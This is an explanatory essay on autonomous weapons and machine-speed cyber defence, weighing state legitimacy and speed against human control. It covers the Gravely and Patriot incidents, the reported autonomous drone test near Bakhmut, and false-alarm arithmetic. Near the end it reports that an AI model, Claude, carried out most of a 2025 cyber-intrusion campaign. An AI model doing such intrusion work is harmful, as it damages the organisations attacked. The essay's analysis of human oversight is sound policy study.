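# Autonomous AI in national defence and the problem of keeping humans in control and accountable

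## What is the dilemma of autonomous defence?

An autonomous defence system is a weapon or cyber defence system that selects and carries out actions without further human approval once someone has activated it. States want such systems largely because some attacks leave no time for a person to approve a response. But citizens expect the use of force to be controlled by people they can question and, if necessary, remove from office. The dilemma of autonomous defence is the conflict between these two demands.

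A naval incident shows how little time people can have to decide. On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. The crew used Phalanx, which Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes as an automated, radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. US officials put the interception about one mile (1.6 km) from the ship. Houthi missiles of this kind fly at around 1,100 km/h, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, roughly 300 metres a second, the missile was about five seconds from the hull, which is too little time to brief a minister and barely enough for a captain to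 understand what must be decided.

The figure needs some care because the decision window may have opened well before the last mile. That window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. Destroyers carry missiles that reach much farther than the Phalanx gun, and *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reports that the defence official who confirmed the interception declined to explain why the crew had fallen back on the gun. The case shows how little a person can add at the last line of defence, but not that nobody could have decided anything earlier. In a sense people had, since someone sent the ship there, armed it and authorised its crew to defend it.

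### Sovereignty and legitimacy

Whether a person or a machine fires the gun matters to a state's standing because of sovereignty, the state's final authority over its territory and people, recognised by its citizens and by other states. Political theorists have disagreed for centuries about where this authority comes from. Jean Bodin, writing in 1576, placed it in a ruler with undivided power. Thomas Hobbes argued that subjects owed obedience to a sovereign who kept them safe, and that the sovereign did not have to answer to them. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau traced authority to the people, who could therefore judge their government.

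In *Impact of AI on State and Government* (2023), Paul Timmers, a researcher on digital policy, divides sovereignty into what belongs to the state, how the state organises itself and who holds power. He places legitimacy under power, drawing on political scientists such as Thomas Biersteker. Legitimacy is internal when citizens accept that the state and its institutions have the right to rule them, and external when other states recognise the state's final authority. In a talk summarised in the University of Miami's *Catch the Replay*, he called internal legitimacy a two-way agreement between citizens and government, and gave Russia not recognising Ukraine as an example of a lack of external legitimacy. Ukraine's government can still have the acceptance of its own citizens, so a state can have internal legitimacy even when another state denies it external legitimacy.

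Strategic autonomy is a means to sovereignty. Timmers defines it as the control, capabilities and capacities a state needs to decide and act on essential aspects of its economy, society and democracy. Capabilities are roughly what a state knows how to do, capacities are how much of it the state can do, and control is the say it has over both. States pursue strategic autonomy by managing risks, working with trusted partners or protecting global common goods. The autonomy of a machine can conflict with the autonomy of a state. An autonomous air defence battery adds to what a country can do in an attack, but it may also reduce the control that the country's own officers and ministers have over what happens.

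*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes between the sovereignty states seek over AI, meaning authority over the systems and the companies behind them, and the sovereignty they seek through AI, meaning the use of those systems to do what sovereign states do. A defence ministry wants both at once, but may get neither in full if private suppliers hold the technology. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026) counts such dependence among the forces eroding the modern state.

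Elsewhere, Timmers writes that maintaining legitimacy has a cost, meaning whatever a society has to put up with so that the state's authority survives. The cost can fall on people's lives, as when a cyberattack keeps patients from urgent treatment, or on their freedoms, as with China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. Cyber threats raise the cost, and the political question becomes how much of it is acceptable. This idea is helpful for thinking about autonomous defence but slightly misleading, because a cost usually means giving up one thing, such as money, to get another. Citizens accept a state's authority both because it is in control and because it protects them, and with autonomous defence the state might give up some of that control to provide that protection.

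### The sovereignty gap

The state's ability to protect companies online is already in doubt. In *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, the Oxford political scientist Lucas Kello uses the term "sovereignty gap" for the government's inability to protect the private sector against all relevant threats. An American oil firm, for example, can reasonably expect the US military to stop pirates from seizing its property in the Persian Gulf, but it cannot have much confidence that the government will keep sophisticated criminals out of its computers. Kello quotes General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, who admitted that if there were a cyberattack against Wall Street, his agencies "would probably not see it."

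Kello's 2017 book, *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, takes the idea further. According to the summary in *Today's Revolution* (Eichensehr 2018), private actors now threaten the security of states, and other private actors provide security that only governments once provided. States cannot even be sure of controlling their conflicts with each other, because a private hacker may step in and make a crisis worse. *The New Cyber Normal* (Malcomson 2019) quotes Kello's line that the "secure belief" in the state as supreme protector is gone.

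An argument for autonomous machines based on the sovereignty gap needs a further claim about speed. Alexander's problem was that his agencies could not see private networks, which is different from reacting too slowly. The remedy Kello examines is to let companies strike at intruders outside their own networks. He rejects it because, he argues, the risks to the defenders, innocent third parties and international stability outweigh the benefits. Timmers uses "sovereignty gap" more broadly, for the combined pressure of international tension, global threats such as cybercrime and pandemics, and digital disruption, but an argument from his definition would also need the claim about speed.

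### The argument, premise by premise

With that claim added, the dilemma looks like this:

1. A state that cannot protect its people loses legitimacy. This is an empirical claim about how citizens and other states react to failure.
2. Against some attacks, effective protection requires a machine to act without waiting for a person. This is also empirical, and it depends on decision windows and on whether slower defences would do.
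3. Handing the action to a machine may remove human control over it, or leave nobody who can properly answer for it. This is empirical too, though engineers and legislators can partly change the answer.
4. A state's right to rule depends partly on people controlling its use of force and answering for it. This is a claim about values.

If all four hold, a state can damage its legitimacy by delegating and can damage it by refusing to delegate.

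The argument uses "legitimacy" in two senses. In the claim that an unprotected people turns away from its state, it means acceptance, which pollsters could in principle measure. In the claim that rulers ought to control force and answer for it, it means something closer to deserving acceptance. These can differ, since citizens might be content with a missile shield that nobody controls, as long as it worked, and a critic could still say that they ought not to be. Anyone who wants to use the word only for acceptance has to show that citizens mind when rulers no longer control force or answer for it. This is an empirical question, and the claim that rulers ought to do both does not settle it.

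The claim about protection is too strong. Kello says that states retain their primacy despite the sovereignty gap, and governments often gain support just after an attack. More plausibly, severe or repeated failures to protect people wear down a state's legitimacy. Timmers asks how many lost lives would put that legitimacy at risk but gives no number, and probably no one could.

The Gravely interception is good evidence about speed, but only for one narrow kind of attack. For software, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an emerging environment where autonomous AI systems interact at machine speed, often with limited human oversight. This only partly supports the premise. Fast attackers are a reason to want fast defenders, but the Carnegie Endowment is warning about deploying such agents at scale without proper governance or security, and a defender's agents could fail in the same way.

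Specialists disagree most directly about whether delegating to AI means losing control. Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, a chapter written to help NATO members and their partners cooperate, argues that people can keep control of AI in defence. If she is right, the dilemma is a problem of design and political will, and a state that loses control does so through its own bad choices.

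Someone who sides with Hobbes can reject the value claim. If a state earns obedience by protecting its people, it loses nothing by protecting them with machines, and there is no dilemma. For someone who sides with Locke or Rousseau, the dilemma is real, because a government that cannot answer for its use of force has broken its side of the agreement. The dilemma is therefore most acute for democracies. An autocrat may also worry about losing control of weapons, but less about having to explain them to a parliament.

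Timmers's earlier work on AI and cybersecurity contains most of the elements of this dilemma but does not quite combine them. In it, he considers an AI system whose defensive choices put some people at risk and not others, and asks what happens to laws written for slow human decisions. In later writing he describes the dilemma more directly, calling it a conundrum: states may now need autonomous AI to rescue their sovereignty, yet using it erodes that sovereignty in the long run. He sees no technical solution so far that keeps humans in control and preserves political accountability, the duty of officeholders to explain decisions to a parliament and public that can sanction or remove them. He also describes the machine as fundamentally uncontrollable. This claim is much stronger than the dilemma requires, and it is the one that Bryson's position contradicts.

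There are two reasons to be cautious about reading Timmers as a writer on weapons. His clearest statement of the conundrum concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *Geopolitical AI*, Timmers (2023) does write that "hard weaponization is hard to put under democratic control", but he means states that use their control of networks of data, computing and talent to coerce others, and he says explicitly that AI weapons are not his subject there. His remedies are also less one-sided than the conundrum suggests. One of his articles, summarised in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, calls for law that stresses "end-to-end accountability" while recognising practical and fundamental limits. Elsewhere he proposes that laws should reduce human oversight once a technology has passed a proper assessment.

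### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control usually start from where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting.

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves each action. For example, the US military's Maven Smart System helps operators identify and strike targets, and routes proposed strikes through the chain of command for approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself but the person can watch and stop it. The Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode in which it engages a target unless an operator intervenes. A person is out of the loop when they have no part in the action once the system is activated, as with a cyber defence program that shuts down part of a power grid on its own.

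These positions describe a procedure, and the procedure can stay the same while the human's actual influence shrinks to nothing. A sailor with a stop button beside a gun that has five seconds to work is formally on the loop, but unless the sailor already has a reason to doubt the target, the gun will have fired before any doubt can form. An approval step can lose its effect in the same way if the approver has no time or information to refuse.

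### Presence, control and answerability

"Keeping a human in the loop" means less than it seems to, because people use the phrase for at least three different things: that a human is present when the system acts, that a human controls what it does, and that a human must answer for the result.

The Patriot's record in Iraq shows that soldiers can be present at a weapon's controls without effectively controlling it. In March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile struck a US Navy jet, as SpaceNews recounts. Soldiers were at the consoles, but the Army had expected heavy missile attacks and gave the batteries considerable autonomy so that they could respond fast enough. Crews therefore had to trust the automation, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors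 introduced by military AI applications* explains. Pentagon investigators listed the automated functions among the causes of the misidentifications. A team from the Army Research Laboratory then recommended rethinking the automation to emphasise "effective operator control", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

The incidents do not make a simple case against automation, either. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the Patriot's performance for most of a year and still judged its missile defence in the war a "substantial success". The investigations also found no obvious person to blame. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* traces the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

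A person can also control a weapon without being present. Suppose a captain sets a defensive gun to fire only at fast, low objects approaching from one direction, and only until dawn, then goes to bed. If the gun reliably keeps to those limits, the sleeping captain has more control over it than a confused operator at a console would. It is harder to say whether that is enough control over a decision to kill.

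Answerability can remain when the other two are missing. In the Netherlands, officials relied partly on software to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and thousands of families suffered serious injustice. Ministers had not picked out the families or used the software themselves, but parliament and the public could still hold them to account, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

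The reverse happens too. Malcomson, drawing on Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, describes an understanding that hackers in Russia were free to attack as long as their victims were outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics. A hacker under that arrangement personally chooses the target and decides when to stop, but the victims live under another government and have nobody they can hold to account.

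## Why might weapons have to act without waiting for a human?

Militaries give four main reasons for letting a weapon act without waiting for a person. An attack may come with too little warning, there may be too many attackers at once, jamming may cut the radio link between weapon and operator, or there may be too few operators. Only the first reason is about speed, though people often describe all four that way, and the four justify quite different amounts of autonomy.

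### Short warning

A defence works only if everything it has to do fits inside the decision window. The threat must be found and classified, the information must reach whoever decides, that person or machine must decide, and the defence must act:

$$t_{detect} + t_{classify} + t_{communicate} + t_{decide} + t_{act} \le \frac{d}{v}$$

Here *d* is the distance at which the threat first comes into view and *v* is its speed. The time to act includes the interceptor's flight time.

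For a missile flying just above the sea, the curve of the Earth limits *d*. The usual approximation, with heights in metres and distance in kilometres, allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air. A radar 20 metres up sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km:

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{5}) \approx 27.6$$

The ship has about 92 seconds to respond to a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of the one that approached the USS Gravely. That falls to 28 seconds if the missile travels at 1,000 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound.

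If detection, classification and communication take 15 seconds and the interceptor flies for 10, the slower missile leaves 67 seconds for a human decision, which is enough for a trained officer. The faster one leaves about three seconds, enough to press a button but not to check anything. The faster missile travels just over three times as fast but leaves less than a twentieth of the decision time, because the other steps take 25 seconds in both cases.

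Navies decided decades ago that some weapons had to fire without waiting for a human. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began fitting around 1980, has an automatic mode, and the crew decides when to switch it on. In this mode, the gun searches with its own radar, selects objects closing fast enough to be a threat, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its bullets. Because it responds to speed and direction, it can fire at things that aren't missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. A Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

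Israel's Iron Dome, which first intercepted a rocket in 2011, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. According to most published accounts, a soldier approves the interceptor's launch. By then the computer has detected, classified and largely chosen the target, and the soldier has seconds to object.

Newer systems automate some steps and can leave others to people. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Automatic aiming saves much of the time a gunner needs without requiring automatic firing.

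### Many attackers at once

An officer who has enough time to decide about one missile may not have enough for many. If the officer has 67 seconds and needs ten for each decision, they can deal with six missiles, and the seventh gets through. A second officer doubles the number they can deal with, but an attacker can usually add missiles more easily than a ship can add officers.

Mass drone attacks on Ukraine exhaust crews and use up interceptors, but they rarely leave anyone only three seconds to decide. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones, some of them decoys, between 11 and 17 May 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Most propeller-driven attack drones fly at under 200 km/h, so one heading for a city far from the front is in the air for an hour or more.

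Jet-powered drones are faster and have been harder to stop. Russia launched around 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame political and military leaders who failed to foresee the change, and they call for new interceptor drones, mass production and the infrastructure to deploy them. They do not list human approval among the causes. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones by late September.

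AI helps with interception. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance, although the defence ministry's rules still require a human to verify the target. Mass attack is therefore a good reason to automate tracking, sorting and steering, but it is a reason to automate the decision to attack only when too many fast threats arrive at once for people to keep up.

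### Jammed radio links

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. A jammer blocks the feed or the pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful radio noise on the same frequencies. Russian units put portable jammers with a reach of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025. The pilot therefore loses control on the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills, Ukraine's own jammers and signal delays of two to three seconds cause similar trouble.

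Engineers responded by moving the last stretch of steering onto the drone. The pilot flies until the target is in view and selects it on the screen. Software on a small onboard computer then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, so the attack can continue if the link is lost. The pilot still chooses the target, but cannot call off or redirect the attack once the link is gone.

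CSIS found that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The gain is smaller when compared with highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30–50% of the time. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. A strike counts as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

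The spread of these drones is harder to measure. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would be about a million. But *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 report for the Institute for the Study of War (Stepanenko, 2025), found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets from 500 metres. Only three months earlier, CSIS had reported an average distance of one kilometre in combat.

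Evidence from 2026 points to much wider use. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that large-scale AI targeting began on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. These AI-guided drones have a range of over 200 km.

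The Kyiv Independent reports that the defence ministry counted 200,218 successful drone strikes of all kinds in June 2026, nearly double the January figure. If only 15% of missions had succeeded, those strikes would have taken over 1.3 million flights. Either success rates have risen a lot, the ministry counts generously, or reusable bombers account for many of the strikes.

Despite wider use of AI, drones generally do not choose their own targets. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, pilots still flew drones manually towards the target and AI took over for the last part. In August, ZN.ua's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ* ("More than 70 AI systems") reported that the ministry wants AI on every front-line drone, with the operator keeping the final decision to attack.

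### Too few operators

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officers told CSIS that their main technological goal was to take people out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People still operated all the machines by remote control. Such an attack saves lives, but it may not save much labour, because the soldiers taken out of the trenches may still be needed to operate the machines.

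Self-steering reduces the skill each operator needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. But using fewer operators means that each must direct more machines, which leaves less attention for each decision. At some point the operator chooses only an area and a type of target, and the drones select and attack the individual targets.

An army can stop well before that point. Shortages vary in severity, and a government can ease them by training more pilots, automating transport or holding less ground. Machines have also not replaced soldiers so far. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* points out that Ukraine has continued to mobilise people for every part of the front.

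### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported on a test in which drones had apparently chosen and killed people on their own. Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said this happened two years earlier near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places it around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

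The operators launched ten quadcopters towards a selected area in what the reports call "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. They sent back no video, so nobody could watch the attack or call it off. UNITED24 Media quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators then flew other drones over the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports at least two deaths.

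The only public evidence for the test is Kokhanovskyy's account. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and its current rules forbid fully autonomous operation. Ars Technica reported the test as a one-time event. As a drone maker, Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making his industry's products seem capable, though admitting to something the ministry prohibits would be an unusual way to promote them. His account is plausible, but the inspection flights could show only what the drones had hit, not why they had attacked it.

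The test may not have been the first of its kind. In 2021, UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link. The experts did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating without one. Russia seems to have tested similar weapons. Stepanenko recounts that a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described, in May 2025, Russian drones that selected their own targets and needed no approval for the final strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six.

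Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it is weak evidence that the army needed such drones. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck. If each hit took one drone, the hit rate was 30%, no better than the low end of what CSIS reports for skilled pilots. Ten drones are too few to support a firm conclusion, and some may have found nothing to attack. But nothing in the account suggests that human pilots would have missed these targets.

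If the drones really attacked "everything" they saw, the only check on who died was the operators' choice of area beforehand. The operators had to be right that nobody in that area was a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender, and that this would remain true until the last drone had struck.

### Is autonomy necessary?

Autonomy is necessary when no defence in which a person decides would protect people well enough. This can be true of defending a ship against a fast missile at close range. The missile has nobody on board, its speed and height make it recognisable, and waiting for a person to decide may mean losing the ship and its crew. An autonomous weapon can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq showed, so the argument for autonomy is much stronger where commanders can keep friendly and civilian aircraft away.

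Forces attacking people can choose when to strike, unlike those defending against missiles. Near Bakhmut, the operators did not have to decide within three seconds, and they could have sent drones that transmitted video. Short warning therefore does not justify a weapon like the one Kokhanovskyy described. Legitimate targets are also harder to recognise when they are people, because soldiers can surrender. A pilot watching a video feed has at least some chance of noticing if they do.

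Jamming adds a little to the case for letting weapons act without waiting for a human. It clearly justifies letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has picked. Planners can pick a fuel depot far behind the front before launch. But if the target is a moving truck about 150 km away and jamming cuts the link on the way, either the drone finds the truck by itself or the army gives up the attack. This is probably the best military case for letting machines choose targets on the offensive. Even so, an army that holds back loses an advantage, and whether the country needs that advantage to survive depends on the war. Mistakes can also kill civilians, as happened in July 2026 when a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

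Each alternative solves part of the problem. Fibre-optic drones send video and receive commands through a thin trailing cable, which jammers cannot affect. Stepanenko found that both armies turned to them in 2024 and 2025, while machine vision was still unreliable. The pilot keeps control until impact, which weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary for short-range attacks. But the drone has to carry the cable, whose weight rules out targets 200 km away, and every drone still needs a pilot.

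Earlier warning can give people much more time to respond to a missile. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 235 km. That gives 13 minutes' warning if the missile flies at 300 metres a second and almost four minutes at 1,000, and people can decide a lot in four minutes. But such aircraft are expensive, an enemy can shoot them down, and few countries can keep one in the air day and night.

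Shelters and dispersal protect targets without anyone having to make a decision during an attack. If a state spreads its aircraft across many airfields and puts concrete around its transformers, each missile that gets through does less damage, so the state loses less by relying on a slower, human-controlled defence. These measures are more limited for ships at sea, which cannot take shelter, and for cities, which cannot disperse.

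One possible policy is to allow autonomy only for defence. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* considers this for NATO and the EU. It argues that the policy would make human control easier to define and might reassure the public, though opponents could respond with better offensive weapons. Under the same proposal, human operators would make the final targeting decisions. That works against slow drones, but when a missile leaves only three seconds to respond, waiting for a human gives up the speed that justified autonomy.

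It is also hard to classify hardware as defensive or offensive. CSIS describes a targeting kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, that fits many kinds of drone and recognises infantry, civilian cars and tanks. Because such a kit can serve either purpose, a rule would have to govern how an army uses it.

### When is "the enemy will do it" a good argument?

In Small Wars Journal, Mako argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their own defences. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". Both may well be right about how states will behave, but neither prediction shows that states need to behave that way.

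An enemy capability creates a need for autonomous weapons only if the enemy has it or is close to having it, it defeats defences in which people decide, and autonomy is a better answer than the alternatives. Faster missiles and coordinated swarms can meet all three conditions, because they leave people less time to decide or too many decisions to make in the time available. An enemy drone that hunts infantry by itself is a reason to build nets, guns and interceptors, but not in itself a reason to build a drone that hunts the enemy's infantry, since that would not stop the drones already coming.

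There is some evidence about the major powers' intentions. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites a January 2026 Pentagon memo setting out plans to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and an analysis of Chinese military purchasing requests that found prototypes able to identify and strike targets. He adds that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. This evidence shows that the major powers want to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, but not that any of them has a weapon that only an autonomous one could stop.

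Ukraine's experience suggests that assumptions about an enemy can easily be wrong. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, and in February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent. Footage a few weeks earlier had shown a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris, and Western experts were already questioning how well it could recognise objects. The Russian drones that caused Ukraine new trouble from the middle of that year were fibre-optic ones, as Stepanenko recounts, which human pilots control through a cable. A year later, Ukraine was still racing to match Russia's production of them.

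## Why might cyber defence have to act without waiting for a human?

People defending a computer network usually cannot work out how soon an attack will do damage, as a ship's crew can with an incoming missile, because an intruder may spend months inside the network and then do the damage in seconds. Whether the defence has to act without waiting for a human depends on how early it can detect the intruder and how much harm a few minutes' delay would do.

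### From alarm to recovery

*Checkmate, cyber security?* (Bosch, Fransen and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an imagined system called Athena that defends an energy company by itself. In the scenario, criminals have tricked employees into giving up their passwords and are looking for machines to infect with ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays.

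Cyber defence starts with monitoring. Sensors around the network record log-ins, traffic and device activity, and detection software looks for anything unusual, which may or may not be an attack. A log-in from Spain at three in the morning, for example, may come from a thief or from an employee on holiday, so the software has to gather more evidence before a response is justified.

Athena would next choose a response. It could watch the intruder for longer, reset the stolen password, disconnect one machine or cut off a whole site. It would compare how well each option should work with how much it would disrupt the company and its customers. It would then isolate the affected machines or block the intruder's connection, and keep monitoring to check that this had worked. The last step, recovery, is to remove the malicious software, fix the flaw that let it in and restore files from backups.

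Machines already do much of the monitoring and detection, but response and recovery still depended heavily on specialists when Bosch and colleagues wrote. Recovery can continue to depend on them, since rebuilding systems often takes days and nobody has to approve it within seconds. The case for acting without waiting for a human therefore applies to choosing a response and carrying out the first isolation or block.

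### Fixed rules and chosen responses

The simplest automated defence follows a rule that someone wrote beforehand, such as "if a laptop starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, disconnect it". Because a person made that decision in advance, nobody has to approve the disconnection when it happens. Power grids have long worked the same way. When a line short-circuits, a device called a protection relay makes a circuit breaker open within about a tenth of a second, and no engineer is expected to approve it first.

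*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes such rules from "agentic" defence, in which the system assesses the situation and chooses among several responses that people have permitted. The human can be out of the loop in both cases, but only with a fixed rule has a person chosen the specific response in advance.

According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual or at an early stage. Safety requirements, fixed rules and human oversight tightly constrain most deployed systems, especially in critical infrastructure, though some now adapt within narrow limits. Armed forces may find it particularly hard to go further. Bosch and colleagues note that rules on classified data can require so much human oversight that autonomous defence becomes unworkable, often where the risk of attack would justify its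 cost.

### How fast are the attacks?

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count found 97,664, double the 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's researchers found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had used one.

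Attackers' speed is harder to establish because measurements differ widely. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker that security researchers maintain, put the average at under a day in 2026, according to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief. But the tracker covers only publicly disclosed flaws with a known exploit, as Tom's Hardware notes. A flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2027 is not in the data yet, so the 2026 average will probably rise. Garrity's median is longer because it includes old flaws that attackers have only just begun to use. He also found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025.

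Some attackers act quickly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers saw one group exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups do so within seven.

These figures are a good reason to fix flaws quickly but a weak one for letting a machine do it without approval, since a person can approve most repairs within a day. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to deal with the riskiest flaws first, and CyberScoop reports that they have three days to fix the worst ones. However, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in Garrity's count on or before the day each flaw was made public, when there may be no repair to install. The defender then has to catch the intruder inside the network.

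Cyber defenders can have very little time to decide. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others. The fastest took 27 seconds. A specialist on duty who sees the alarm can do a lot in 29 minutes but almost nothing in 27 seconds.

Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time before one criminal group handed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, and it does not mean that the damage follows 22 seconds later. In the espionage cases that Kutscher's company, Mandiant, investigated, the intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

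AI will probably make fast cyberattacks more common. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which Anthropic's Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the operation, reducing months of skilled work to a few days. Anthropic blamed Chinese state hackers. In a British government test in 2026, a newer Claude model completed a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled against a well-secured network with active defenders. Stronger models have appeared since, so that result may be out of date.

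### False alarms

Acting quickly helps only if the alarm is right. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It sounds excellent, but it produces about ten correct alarms a day and 1,000 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is about 1%:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.0098$$

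The detector is wrong so often because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 100,000 to one. Specialists call this the base-rate problem.

If every alarm triggers isolation, the defence disconnects a machine every 90 seconds, and 99 out of 100 disconnections are mistakes. If each disconnection lasts 15 minutes, about ten machines are offline by mistake at any moment. A large office could tolerate that, but a hospital or a power company might not. An attacker who understood the detector could also set off alarms on purpose and make the defence shut down the network.

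Sending every alarm to a person takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, 1,010 alarms take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 analysts. If the alarms queue, the real one may wait for hours.

For even half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to be much better, wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless event in 100,000. Adding a second check is often easier. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps nearly all the real ones, about ten real and ten false alarms remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and programs that look at the same data may well make the same ones.

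Bosch and colleagues write that cutting false alarms to near zero "seems a precondition" for taking the human out of the loop. That standard is about right for responses that could hurt people, but it is too strict as a general rule because some mistakes do very little harm.

### The governance latency gap

Most rules for cyber defence rely on a person to notice an incident, consider the options and authorise a response. Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term "governance latency gap" for cases where safe operation requires a faster response than human judgement, authorisation or accountability processes allow. A power grid, for example, may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while official procedures take minutes or longer.

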